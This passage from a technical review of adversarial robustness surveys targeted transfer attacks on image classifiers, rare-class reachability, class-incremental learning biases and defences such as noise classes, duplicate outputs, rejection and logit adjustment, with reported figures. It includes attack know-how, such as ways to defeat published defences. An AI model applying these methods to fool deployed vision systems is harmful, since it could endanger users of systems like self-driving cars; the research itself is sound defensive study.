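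Compared with the plain logit loss, this method raised the success rate for random targets from 70.0% to 74.9% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 42.6% to 48.1% in the opposite direction. When the researchers created the perturbation using three networks and tested it on a fourth, the average rose from 65.0% to 67.9%. With the least likely class as the target, success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose by 2.9 points. Suppressing favoured labels helps, but it removes only a small part of the difficulty of reaching an unlikely class.

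### Random and least likely targets

Most transfer studies assign each image a random target class. A class that a model seldom predicts will usually rank low for any given image, so tests with low-ranked targets are more relevant to rare classes. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank in the original prediction. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the unseen network. The last column gives success with random targets between the same two networks.

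| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 1,000th | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 2020 | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 25.1% | 42.6% |
| Plain logit, 2020 | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 72.5% |
| Cross-entropy, 2023 | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 7.0% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy with T = 5, 2023 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 58.8% | 77.8% |
| Logits divided by the top gap, 2023 | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% | 76.5% |
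| Cosine with target's weights, 2023 | 92.4% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 66.3% | 77.2% |

Attacks succeed less often on less likely target classes whichever loss they use, but the drop is much larger for some losses. In the 2020 tests, cross-entropy worked better than the plain logit when the target was the second most likely class, but it reached the least likely class less than half as often as the logit did. A tester who tried only likely targets would therefore choose the wrong loss for a rare class. With the best loss, the attack reached the least likely class for two-thirds of the images.

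Two rows may exaggerate how badly their losses handle unlikely targets. An attack should reach random targets about as often as targets in the middle of the ranking, and in most rows it does. But in the 2023 tests, the cross-entropy reached 42.7% of random targets and only 23.7% of those ranked 500th, and dividing by the top gap shows a similar mismatch. Some setting probably differed between the experiments.

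The least likely class can be easier to reach than a random one. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zeng and colleagues found that attacks usually succeeded more often when they targeted the least likely class. They noticed that the original label returned less often for these targets. On DenseNet-121 with the plain logit loss, for example, the success rates were 5.5% for least likely targets and 3.6% for random ones. Both rates are low, and the difference is about 19 of 1,000 images.

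Low success rates can also reflect the type of attack. For ten targets, attacks using the plain logit loss on ResNet-50 succeeded against Inception-v3 for 11.6% of images, while generators trained for the same targets reached 39.8% within the same budget. Training such a generator requires real images of the target class, though, and an attacker may have few if the class is rare.

### When the models share no labels

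The losses above all require the surrogate to have an output for the target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, removed that requirement by aiming at a related class, which they call a proxy:

1. Show the unseen model some images from each of the surrogate's classes and record which labels it gives them.
2. Choose as the proxy a surrogate class whose images often receive the wanted label.
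3. Build a perturbation on the surrogate that targets the proxy.

Step 1 takes a limited number of queries and needs only the predicted labels. For step 3, the researchers compared an output-layer attack that uses the cross-entropy with an attack on the surrogate's intermediate features. The second attack attaches small classifiers to several layers, each trained to recognise the proxy from that layer's features. It then maximises the average over those layers of

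p(proxy | features) + η × ‖change in features‖ / ‖original features‖

where η is a weight. The first part makes the features resemble the proxy's, and the second moves them away from the original image's.

To test the method, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained two surrogates on 15 of them and six other networks on the remaining 15. The table shows average results on those six networks at a budget of 16/255. The last column counts any wrong label the feature attack produced.

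| Target | Proxy | Target reached, output attack | Target reached, feature attack | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% | 42.5% |

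The same target, "large vehicle", seems easy to reach with one proxy and nearly unreachable with another. All the pairs in the table had shown strong links in step 1, so a strong link does not guarantee success. Success also depends on the starting image. With lizards as the proxy, the feature attack made the networks classify 84% of monkey images as snakes, but only 32% of clothing images.

The feature attack's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Both attacks ran for only ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues had found that output-layer attacks need hundreds. They also compared the two kinds of attack on models with the same labels, using equal numbers of steps and no limit on the perturbation. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the plain logit loss reached 84.1%, while a feature attack combined with the cross-entropy reached 65.8%. An output-layer attack with a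 better loss and more steps might therefore also do better when the labels differ.

In another of the experiments, with monkeys as the proxy, the feature attack reached "mustelids", the weasel family, for 24% of images. Refining each perturbation with 1,000 queries to the unseen model raised this to 81%, while 1,000 queries without a transferred starting point reached the class for 30%. If the refined perturbations stayed within the original budget, the class was reachable for about three-quarters of the images on which the transfer alone had failed.

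### Changing the image during the attack

Even the best of these losses transfer poorly if the attack gives the surrogate the same version of the image at every step. Zhao and colleagues found that randomly resizing and padding the image at each step greatly improved targeted transfer, and that momentum or gradient smoothing made little difference without it. Liu and colleagues developed this idea further in S4ST, first released in 2024 and since revised. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a calibrated loss and 900 steps, and tested the perturbations on 14 unseen networks, seven convolutional and seven transformer-based.

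| Random changes to the image at each step | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Usual resizing and padding | 22.4% |
| Scaling up and down over a wider range | 58.2% |
| Same, with flips and colour changes | 76.8% |
| Same, with each block of the image scaled separately | 83.0% |

The first row and the last differ only in how the attack changes the image, so the loss and the number of steps cannot explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to how developers train image networks. Nearly all of these networks train on randomly scaled images, so a perturbation that still works after scaling is more likely to use features the networks share. The best earlier method of this kind averaged 68.8% in their comparison.

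Attackers can also improve a perturbation after the main attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes optimising finished examples further and averaging the versions produced along the way. For transfer between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, this raised the success rate with cross-entropy loss from 11.3% to 50.3%, with smaller gains for the plain logit loss.

None of these experiments gives a separate success rate for classes that were rare in training. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images for most classes, so even the tests with the least likely target used classes that the networks had learned well. Rarity should make transfer harder if it affects only the unseen model. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the unseen model's logit for the tail class could start 4.6 lower than that of a surrogate trained on balanced data. In the example where 70% of each change carries over, the target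 would then need a lead of 9.1 on the surrogate instead of 2.6. That is close to the lead of about 10 at which the cross-entropy stalls, so a tester should use the plain logit or a calibrated loss before concluding that a tail class cannot be reached.

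## Classes added after training and classes meant to catch bad inputs

A class added after training can be one of the easiest to reach or one of the hardest, depending on how the developer added it. If the developer has many new images but kept only a few old ones, the old classes become the rare ones. If the new class has only a few images, the model may rarely predict it. A class meant to catch noise or perturbed inputs may have more training examples than any other and still miss most of the inputs an attacker would use.

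### Plentiful new data and few old examples

In class-incremental learning, a network learns classes in batches and must choose among all the classes it has seen. Developers often can't keep all the old training images, so they store a small sample and mix it with the new data. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divided CIFAR-100 into five batches of 20 classes and stored 2,000 old images in total. When the last batch arrived, each of the 80 old classes had 25 stored images and each new class had 500, a ratio of 20. In an ideal classifier, that ratio gives a new class a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0, over an old class that fits the input equally well. In their ImageNet experiment, with ten batches of 100 classes and 20,000 stored images, the ratio reached about 58 and the lead about 4.1.

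Such training usually includes distillation, which here means teaching the updated network to reproduce the previous network's confidences in the old classes. In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how distillation affects the errors, using the same five batches. After the last batch, the network assigned 4,314 of the 8,000 test images from old classes to one of the 20 new classes, and 1,012 to a wrong old class. It mislabelled only 383 of the 2,000 images from new classes. On average, each new class received six or seven times as many predictions as each old class, although the test set had the same number of images from each class.

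Without distillation, the model assigned 4,027 images of old classes to new classes and 1,333 to the wrong old class. Distillation therefore reduced confusion among the old classes but slightly increased the bias towards the new ones. The distillation loss compares confidences only among the old classes, so raising every new class's logit doesn't change it.

The bias also appears when a network sees each new image only once. Shen, Jie and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework*, trained on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with a memory of 1,000 old images. After each pair, the newest classes had much higher average logits than the older ones. Their method replaces the last layer with a rule that assigns each input to the class whose stored images have the nearest average features. The boundaries then lie halfway between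 the averages, whatever the class frequencies. Every class with a distinct average has a region in feature space, since features equal to that average are assigned to the class. However, an average of only a few stored images may be inaccurate.

### Correcting the last layer

Wu and colleagues suspected that much of the bias was in the last layer, because each class has its own weights there, while all the classes share the other layers. They froze the other layers and retrained the last one on all the old and new training images. Accuracy over the 100 classes rose from 40.3% to 60.9%.

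A developer who no longer has the old images can't do this, so the researchers proposed adjusting the logits of the new classes:

qₖ = αoₖ + β

Here oₖ is the original logit of new class k. All new classes share α and β, and the old classes keep their logits. To fit α and β, the researchers hold back a tenth of the stored old images, only two or three per class in this experiment, and the same number per class from the new data. They then minimise the cross-entropy on these images while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The adjustment achieved about four-fifths of the gain from retraining the last layer.

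Weight aligning, the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no held-out images. They found that the new classes had much longer weight vectors than the old ones. Weight aligning multiplies every new class's weight vector by

γ = average length of the old classes' weight vectors / average length of the new classes' weight vectors

In a last layer without constants, this also multiplies the new logits by γ. If the new vectors are 1.5 times as long as the old ones, γ is 0.67. A new class's logit of 9 would then drop to 6, below an old class's logit of 7.

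Zhao and colleagues also keep the weights positive during training, because negative weights add to a vector's length without raising its logit. When the features are non-negative, positive weights also prevent negative logits, which multiplication by γ would raise instead of lower.

| Training method | Accuracy on 100 classes, Wu and colleagues | Accuracy on 100 classes, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
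| Cross-entropy alone | 39.8% | 43.3% |
| With distillation | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| With distillation and the paper's correction | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Last layer retrained on all images | 60.9% | – |
| Whole network trained on all images | – | 70.1% |

The features still distinguish the old classes fairly well, and much of those classes' disadvantage comes from a shift that the new classes share. An attacker who starts from an image of a new class has to overcome this shift to reach any old class, so correcting it should bring the old classes closer. Neither study tested attacks on its networks, so the size of that effect is unknown.

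A network can have this bias even if its weight vectors are all the same length. When Zhao and colleagues forced every weight vector to have length 1 during training, accuracy reached only 46.0%. They suggest that the bias in the features became worse. A tester should therefore count the predictions for each class as well as measure the weights.

### When the old examples are synthetic

Old classes can be at a disadvantage because their training images are of a different kind, even if there are enough of them. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) studies networks that keep no old photographs. They train on pictures of the old classes from a text-to-image generator and real photographs of the new classes. During training, any feature that separates generated pictures from photographs also separates old classes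 from new ones.

At test time every image is a real photograph, and the network assigns most photographs of old classes to the newest classes. It can still tell old classes apart when choosing only among classes it learned together. Generating more pictures of the same kind would not remove this shortcut.

The paper's remedy also generates pictures of the new classes and compares their features with those of real photographs from the same classes. It removes the difference in averages, finds the main remaining directions in which generated and real pictures differ, and shrinks all features along those directions. It doesn't remove the directions completely because that could also discard information about the classes. The paper reports better accuracy than other methods that store no old images.

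An attacker might exploit the shortcut to reach the old classes by perturbing a photograph until its features resemble those of a generated picture. The paper's experiments concern ordinary accuracy, but a tester could test this idea by comparing attacks before and after the correction.

### A class added from a handful of examples

Generalised few-shot learning adds a class from very few examples, often one to five, and tests it alongside the old classes. Developers often freeze the features because so few images can't reliably retrain them. Which classes the network is then biased towards depends on how they set the new class's weights.

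A simple method uses the average features of the examples as the weight vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the features of images from the class scatter around their true average in many dimensions, with a total variance equal to the squared length of that average. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about 1/√(1 + 1/n) for n examples:

| Examples of the class | 1 | 5 | 25 | 500 |
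|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true direction | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The average logit on the class's own images falls by the same factor. With one example, it is 29% lower than it would be with an accurate weight vector. The logits of old classes with hundreds of examples barely fall, so the classifier will assign many images of the new class to similar old classes. Class-incremental learning with plentiful new data has the opposite bias, toward new classes.

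The new class's region may still be fairly easy to reach, even if the model seldom predicts that class. The boundary between two weight vectors of equal length lies halfway between them, even if one vector is inaccurate. The inaccuracy moves the region away from real images of the class, but an attacker doesn't need to make an image that belongs to the class.

Training the new weights with cross-entropy can even favour the new class. If the developer uses only images of that class, each step adds a positive multiple of their features to its weight vector. With non-negative features, this never lowers the class's logit on any input. Training on old images would lower the logit, and including all of them would also make the new class a tail class.

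These deductions concern only the last layer. The frozen layers learned to distinguish other classes, so there may be no image within the perturbation budget that makes them produce the features the new class requires.

### Pushing features into old classes

One training method uses a targeted attack to make up for missing old examples. Kim, Park and Han (2024), in *Cross-Class Feature Augmentation for Class Incremental Learning*, turn examples of other classes into extra examples of old ones:

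1. Compute the features that enter the last layer for a training image.
2. Choose as the target the old class with the highest confidence, leaving out the image's own class.
3. Change the features with ten PGD steps so that the previous network's last layer moves towards the target.
4. Label the changed features with whatever class that last layer now predicts.
5. Train the new network on these features along with the ordinary examples.

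Kim and colleagues first trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, then added the other 50 one at a time, storing 20 images per old class. Average accuracy over the stages was 58.0% without the extra examples. With them, it was 60.7% when the target was the most likely old class, 59.9% when it was a random old class, and 57.4% when it was the least likely one. They suggest that gradients towards unlikely classes may be unstable. Ten attack steps may also have been too few to reach those classes. Because step 4 relabels every failure, the accuracy figures don't show how often the attack reached its target.

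The method also changes the network's 64 features directly and by a large amount. If the feature vector has length 1 after normalisation, ten steps in a consistent direction move it by between 0.6 and 1.6, which is comparable to its length. Reaching an old class this way is only weak evidence that a small change to the pixels could reach it too.

The experiment shows that developers can favor either the old classes or the new ones. With nine extra examples per real one instead of three, the network forgot less about the old classes, but its accuracy on new classes fell from 72.1% to 65.2%. Overall accuracy was highest with five extra examples.

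### An output for noise

A developer can also add a class for inputs that show no object. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a class of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier. In one set of experiments, they used five times as many noise images as photographs, so the noise class had about 50 times as many examples as the average photograph class. Accuracy on ordinary test images improved slightly for 11 of 12 training sets. The classifiers labelled only about 0.1 to 5 of every 10,000 test photographs as noise.

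The noise class is therefore a head class in training, but the classifier predicts it extremely rarely on photographs. Its many examples may hardly move the decision boundary, because class frequency matters less when classes are far apart, as noise and photographs are. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a typical image of uniform noise is at least 16 away from any photograph in L2 distance. A perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.7.

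The training examples leave a wide gap in which the network can place the boundary almost anywhere, so small perturbations may never enter the noise class. Fan and Yezzi did not test whether the noise class caught adversarial examples or an attacker could reach it.

If a classifier labels nearly all random images as noise, its noise class fills almost the entire input space, but adding that class may hardly move the boundary between cats and dogs near real photographs.

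### An output for perturbed images

Adversarial examples resemble an attacker's inputs more closely than random noise does. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues proposed NULL labelling, which trains an extra NULL output on adversarial examples. The network learns to give NULL more confidence as the perturbation grows. These examples lie near real images, but only in the directions that the training attack tends to take. An attack with a different loss or norm may move the image in another direction and miss the NULL region.

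Hosseini and colleagues designed the defence for transfer attacks, in which the attacker's surrogate has no NULL output. An attacker who can inspect the defended network can treat NULL as another class to avoid. The Carlini-Wagner loss does this automatically in a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker must stop counting a NULL output as a success.

### Outputs that duplicate the real classes

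Target training tries to defend against adversarial examples by putting a harmless class right next to every image. Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, gives each class a duplicate output and trains on every image twice, once with its usual label and once with the duplicate's. The cross-entropy for two conflicting labels is lowest when each gets half the confidence. A training image therefore lies close to the boundary between its class and the duplicate, and an untargeted attack that minimizes the change to the image crosses that boundary and stops. The classifier adds the confidences of each class and its duplicate to make a prediction, so crossing the boundary doesn't change the final label.

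The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks that minimise the perturbation. For the last column, Lindqvist built the perturbations on the undefended network and then tested them on the defended one.

| Attack | Undefended network | Target training, attacked directly | Target training, transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 8.8% | 85.6% | 69.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 42.0% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
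| DeepFool | 9.2% | 86.6% | 74.8% |

The target-trained network had 86.7% accuracy on clean images, so the direct attacks had almost no effect. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who works from another network, so the lower accuracy in the last column suggests that the direct attacks were faulty. Accuracy also rose slightly, to 86.2%, when Lindqvist increased the L2 attack from 1,000 steps to 100,000, which is another sign of a fault. Transferred perturbations from attacks that don't minimise the change reduced accuracy much further, to 36.8% with PGD and 34.7% with a high-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

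An attacker who knows the defence can combine each pair of outputs before computing the loss. If class k has logit zₖ and its duplicate has z′ₖ, adding their confidences is equivalent to using the single logit

mₖ = ln(exp(zₖ) + exp(z′ₖ))

The target-trained network is thus an ordinary classifier with logits mₖ, and an attack on those logits can't target a duplicate as if it were a wrong class. If each class and its duplicate have equal logits, mₖ is zₖ + ln 2. The boundaries between real classes are then the same as they would be without the duplicates.

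Lindqvist assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but excludes targeted attacks and acknowledges that they might defeat it. In the adaptive evaluation, Lindqvist argues that methods used against earlier defences don't apply, but doesn't try an attack on the combined confidences. For PGD and other attacks that don't minimise the perturbation, Lindqvist trains the duplicates on adversarial examples and assumes that the attacker uses the same kind of attack. The high accuracy under direct attack is therefore weak evidence of how far an image is from another real class.

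### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also reject inputs without an extra class, by setting a minimum for the highest softmax confidence. With two classes, a threshold of 0.9 requires the larger logit to exceed the other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The threshold rejects inputs close to any boundary, regardless of how they were produced, but accepts inputs well past the boundary. A noise class might catch some inputs that a threshold accepts, such as those Hein and colleagues found near noise images, which had almost 100% confidence.

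Confidence alone is a weak test of whether a classifier has labeled a perturbed image correctly. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an ordinary network had 0.22% accuracy on all images and 0.18% on the images it accepted. For an adversarially trained network, rejection raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%.

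The method adds an output, A(x), that estimates how much the classifier's confidence should fall. During training, A(x) times the highest confidence should match the confidence in the true class. If the highest confidence is above 0.5, the prediction is correct exactly when the confidence in the true class is also above 0.5. A perfectly accurate A(x) would therefore separate right from wrong predictions among these inputs.

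Pang and colleagues prove that some error in A(x) can be tolerated if the confidence threshold is higher. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs where the error is too large, so an attacker can search for those. The researchers report that the method improved adversarially trained networks, including under attacks designed to evade rejection.

A confidence threshold can also make a tail class harder to recognise. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives an image's correct class a lead of 3.0 over one rival, for a confidence of 0.95. If an imbalance ratio of 20 removes that lead, the confidence falls to 0.5, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the image. The same threshold makes the tail class harder for an attacker to reach, so the classifier may appear more robust while rejecting images that belong to the class.

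Some evaluations count every rejected adversarial example as a success for the defence. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can be misleading. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which rejects low-confidence inputs, on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.8% of clean images and achieved 75.5% robust accuracy by the usual measure. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, could cause a rejection. Causing a rejection may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a self-driving car from reading a speed-limit sign.

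Chen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, rejection can trade one kind of error for another. Suppose a classifier rejects every image within distance b of its decision boundary, and an attacker can change an image by at most ε. To get a wrong label, the attacker must move the image at least b past the boundary, which is possible only if the image starts within ε − b of it. But a change of size r can cause a rejection if the image starts within r + b of the boundary. If ε is 8 and b is 2, images more than 6 from the boundary are safe from wrong labels, while a change of 1 can cause a rejection for any image within 3.

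The researchers used this analysis to design a defence and tested it with attacks adapted to the rejection method. They measured a loss that counts wrong labels and penalises rejections more heavily when the perturbation is smaller. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced this loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training. To judge whether a rare class is reachable in a classifier that can reject inputs, a tester should report how often the attack reached the target class, ended in another class or caused a rejection at each perturbation budget.

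## Making rare classes recognisable, and what that does to attacks

A confidence threshold makes a rare class harder for an attacker to reach, but it also rejects many real images of that class. Developers who care about rare classes usually want the classifier to recognise them more often. The simplest way is to raise the rare classes' scores, which moves their boundaries towards the common classes. An attacker can then reach a rare class with a smaller perturbation.

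### Adjusting the logits

Unequal training data give a head class a lead over a tail class that fits the input equally well. Menon and colleagues remove this lead at prediction time by choosing the class with the highest value of

zₖ − τ ln πₖ

Here πₖ is the share of training examples in class k, and τ sets how much of the correction to apply. If the softmax confidences were the true probabilities, τ = 1 would remove the lead exactly. Real networks' confidences often differ from the true probabilities, so developers tune τ on held-out data.

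The correction can also go into training. The logit-adjusted loss, also called balanced softmax, for an example of class y is

−ln [exp(z_y + τ ln π_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + τ ln πⱼ)]

The sign is now positive because the loss includes the frequency term, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Its plain logits give the corrected prediction.

In the earlier case of 100 head examples, one tail example and equal starting logits, ordinary cross-entropy made the head examples push the tail logit down by a total of 50, while the tail example pushed it up by 0.5. Under the adjusted loss with τ = 1, each head example pushes the tail logit down by 1/101, for a total of 100/101, or about 0.99. The tail example pushes it up by the same amount, so the two cancel.

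The adjusted loss also requires a larger lead on rare examples. If the head class is 100 times as frequent as the tail class, the tail class must lead by 4.6 on a tail example to bring the loss down to what a tie would give under the ordinary loss. Menon and colleagues see this as an advantage over multiplying the loss on rare examples, which has little effect once the network fits all its training data. But when the lead m is much larger than 4.6, the adjusted loss is close to 100e^(−m), which is also what multiplying the ordinary loss by 100 gives. The advantage should therefore fade in very long training.

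Adding to a logit differs from rescaling a class's weights, the other common correction. If a rare class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, no rescaling by positive numbers can put the rare class first, but a large enough addition can.

Logit adjustment assumes that a class's training images resemble its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of tail images can't represent the variety in the test set, so a tail class may still be at a disadvantage after the adjustment. Better estimates of the frequency term seem to help only a little. *Prior2Posterior* reports that its estimates add 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the accuracy of existing methods on two large long-tailed datasets.

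### The three-class example after adjustment

In the earlier example, the input (2, 1) has logits of 6 for A, 4 for B and 3 for R. R was 2.24 away, and with non-negative features it tied with the other classes only at the origin. Suppose A and B are equally common and R is 100 times rarer. Apart from a constant shared by all classes, the adjustment then adds τ ln 100 to R's logit.

| τ | Added to R's logit | R's logit at the input | Distance to R | Distance to B |
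|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 4.15 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 7.61 | 0 | 1.14 |

With half the correction, R is 0.31 from the input and is now the nearest wrong class. B is slightly farther away than before, because R now covers the point where A used to meet B. R also has a proper region among non-negative features, so the correction has made an unreachable class reachable. With the full correction, the model labels the input R without any attack. If the input belongs to A, the correction has caused a new error.

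Adjusting the logits at prediction time leaves the network unchanged and raises the rarest class's logit relative to every other class. Every perturbed input that the model assigned to this class before the adjustment therefore stays in it, and others may be added. For a fixed set of starting images, the share from which an attacker can reach the class can't fall at any perturbation budget. A class of middling frequency gains on more common classes but loses to rarer ones, so it could become harder to reach.

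In the earlier example of two normal distributions, with a frequency ratio of 100, the full correction returns the boundary to the midpoint. This reduces errors on unperturbed rare inputs from 19.8% to 2.3%, but raises the success rate of attacks into the rare class from 1.5% to 14%.

### RoBal

In 2021, Wu and colleagues combined corrections for class frequency with adversarial training in a method called RoBal. They changed three parts of the classifier.

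Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer with a cosine classifier. Its logit for a class is s cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, and s is a fixed scale of 10. The lengths of the two vectors therefore no longer affect the logit. They removed the effect of weight length because weight vectors are usually shorter for rarer classes, and the effect of feature length because successful attacks tended to lengthen the feature vector more than failed ones did. The cosine layer alone lowered clean accuracy from 62.33% to 56.59% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.15% to 27.23%.

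Training then used margins that depend on class size. For an image of class y and a rival class i, the loss adds this amount to the rival's lead:

m = [τ_b ln(nᵢ/n_y) + τ_m ln(n_y/n_min)] / s + m₀

Here nᵢ and n_y are the numbers of training images in the two classes, and n_min is the number in the smallest class. The τ_b term is logit adjustment. On its own it would let images of common classes score below rarer classes with little penalty, so the τ_m term restores some of the margin for larger classes. The constant m₀ adds a small margin for every pair of classes. With τ_b = 1.5, τ_m = 0.3, m₀ = 0.1 and an imbalance ratio of 50, an image of the rarest class must lead the most common class by 0.69 in cosine to get the loss that a tie would give without these terms. An image of the most common class gets that loss even when it trails the rarest class by 0.37.

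RoBal can also adjust the boundary at prediction time by subtracting a multiple of each class's log frequency from its score. This adjustment substitutes for the class-dependent margins used in training. It raised clean accuracy from about 63% to 75.5% without those margins, but when training used strong margins, making no adjustment worked best.

The table gives results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Wu and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks because they found the other two added very little.

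| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.33% | 28.15% |
| With logit adjustment at prediction | 74.25% | 30.45% |
| With logit adjustment in training | 74.46% | 30.55% |
| RoBal | 74.51% | 32.04% |

Logit adjustment alone accounts for almost all of the gain in clean accuracy and about 60% of the gain under attack. The results are similar whether the developer applies it during training or afterwards.

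Li and colleagues later found that PGD had overestimated RoBal's robustness. When they multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, the accuracy of a RoBal network fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. They attribute the original figure to vanishing gradients. The averaged direction that Wu and colleagues found in their own rescaling experiment seems a better explanation, because larger logits would make vanishing worse. Under AutoAttack, which is less sensitive to the scale of the logits, the network's accuracy was 31.1%.

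### Steering the adversarial examples

REAT, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to spread adversarial examples more evenly over the classes:

1. Count how many adversarial examples the network assigned to each class in the previous pass through the data.
2. Give a class a larger weight if it received few of them.
3. Multiply the attack's loss by these weights when making the next set of examples.
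4. Train on the new examples with balanced softmax, and add a term that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes.

At an imbalance ratio of 50, REAT reached 67.3% clean accuracy and 32.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.1% and 31.1% for RoBal on the same type of network. Balanced softmax with ordinary PGD examples already reached 67.0% and 31.2%. REAT's reweighted attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 31.7%, a gain about as large as the standard errors, and its feature term added another 0.4 points.

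It is also unclear how the weights would change the attack. If the weight in the published loss belongs to the image's own class, it multiplies that image's loss by a positive number. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so it would take the same steps with or without the weight. The fivefold rise in examples landing in tail classes may therefore come mostly from balanced softmax.

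### Learning from a balanced teacher

Even after adjusting for class frequency, the network still trains on few tail images. Cho and colleagues address this by training a teacher network on a balanced set. At an imbalance ratio of 50, they repeat tail images and discard head images until every class has 25 times as many images as the smallest class originally had. After adversarial training on this set, the teacher guides a second network that trains on all the data. The second network uses balanced softmax and learns to match its outputs on perturbed images to the teacher's outputs on the clean versions.

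The table shows each method's best saved network on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50.

| Method | Clean, all | Clean, tail | PGD, all | PGD, tail | AutoAttack, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.7% | 12.7% | 29.3% | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| With balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 68.4% | 63.2% | 35.9% | 22.0% | 32.3% |
| REAT | 68.3% | 69.5% | 36.0% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 70.4% | 35.3% | 33.1% | 28.8% |
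| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 73.8% | 38.9% | 36.9% | 34.3% |

Self-distillation makes tail images recognisable and also makes their correct labels harder to change by attack. PGD made the self-distilled network mislabel half of the tail images it had labelled correctly, compared with about 92% for plain adversarial training. Across all classes, the figure for the self-distilled network was 45%.

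Cho and colleagues claim a gain of 20.3 points over RoBal in tail accuracy under PGD. That figure compares networks at the end of training, when RoBal's tail accuracy had dropped to 15.9% and their own was still 36.2%. The gain is 3.8 points between the best saved networks. A developer who saves the best network would see the smaller gain, although PGD probably overstates RoBal's robustness here too.

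### Different perturbation sizes for different classes

Adversarial training normally gives every image the same perturbation budget. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the underlying assumption that adversarial examples must inherit the imbalance of the clean data. Its method, RobustLT, uses larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes. Each image still produces one adversarial example, so the number of examples per class stays the same, but the perturbation size changes how much space around each image the network must learn to assign to that image's class.

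Let K_y be the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in class y. The budget for class y is

ε_y = ε [(1 − α) + α √(ln K_y) / M]

where M is the average of √(ln K) over all training images, so the average budget remains ε. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50, with ε = 8/255 and the chosen α of 0.3, the largest class gets a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest gets 12.9/255. RobustLT also raises all budgets gradually from zero during the first part of training, so that the adversarial examples change less abruptly from one pass to the next.

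The supporting theory models the two classes as normal distributions. Suppose their means are 8 apart, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the common class is 100 times as frequent as the rare one. If training moves every input 0.5 towards the other class, the best boundary lies 4.66 from the common class's mean. Raising the rare class's perturbation to 2.26 moves the boundary back to the midpoint between the means. This works only if the classes are far enough apart. When the means are 4 apart, using different perturbation sizes for the two classes can offset a frequency ratio of at most about 7.

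Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six existing methods. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points. The best combination, with balanced softmax and extra data augmentation, rose from 34.6% to 37.5%. The gains on tail classes are harder to compare with those in other papers, because "tail" here means the 80% of classes with the fewest images. At a ratio of 50, that includes a class with more than 40% as many images as the largest class.

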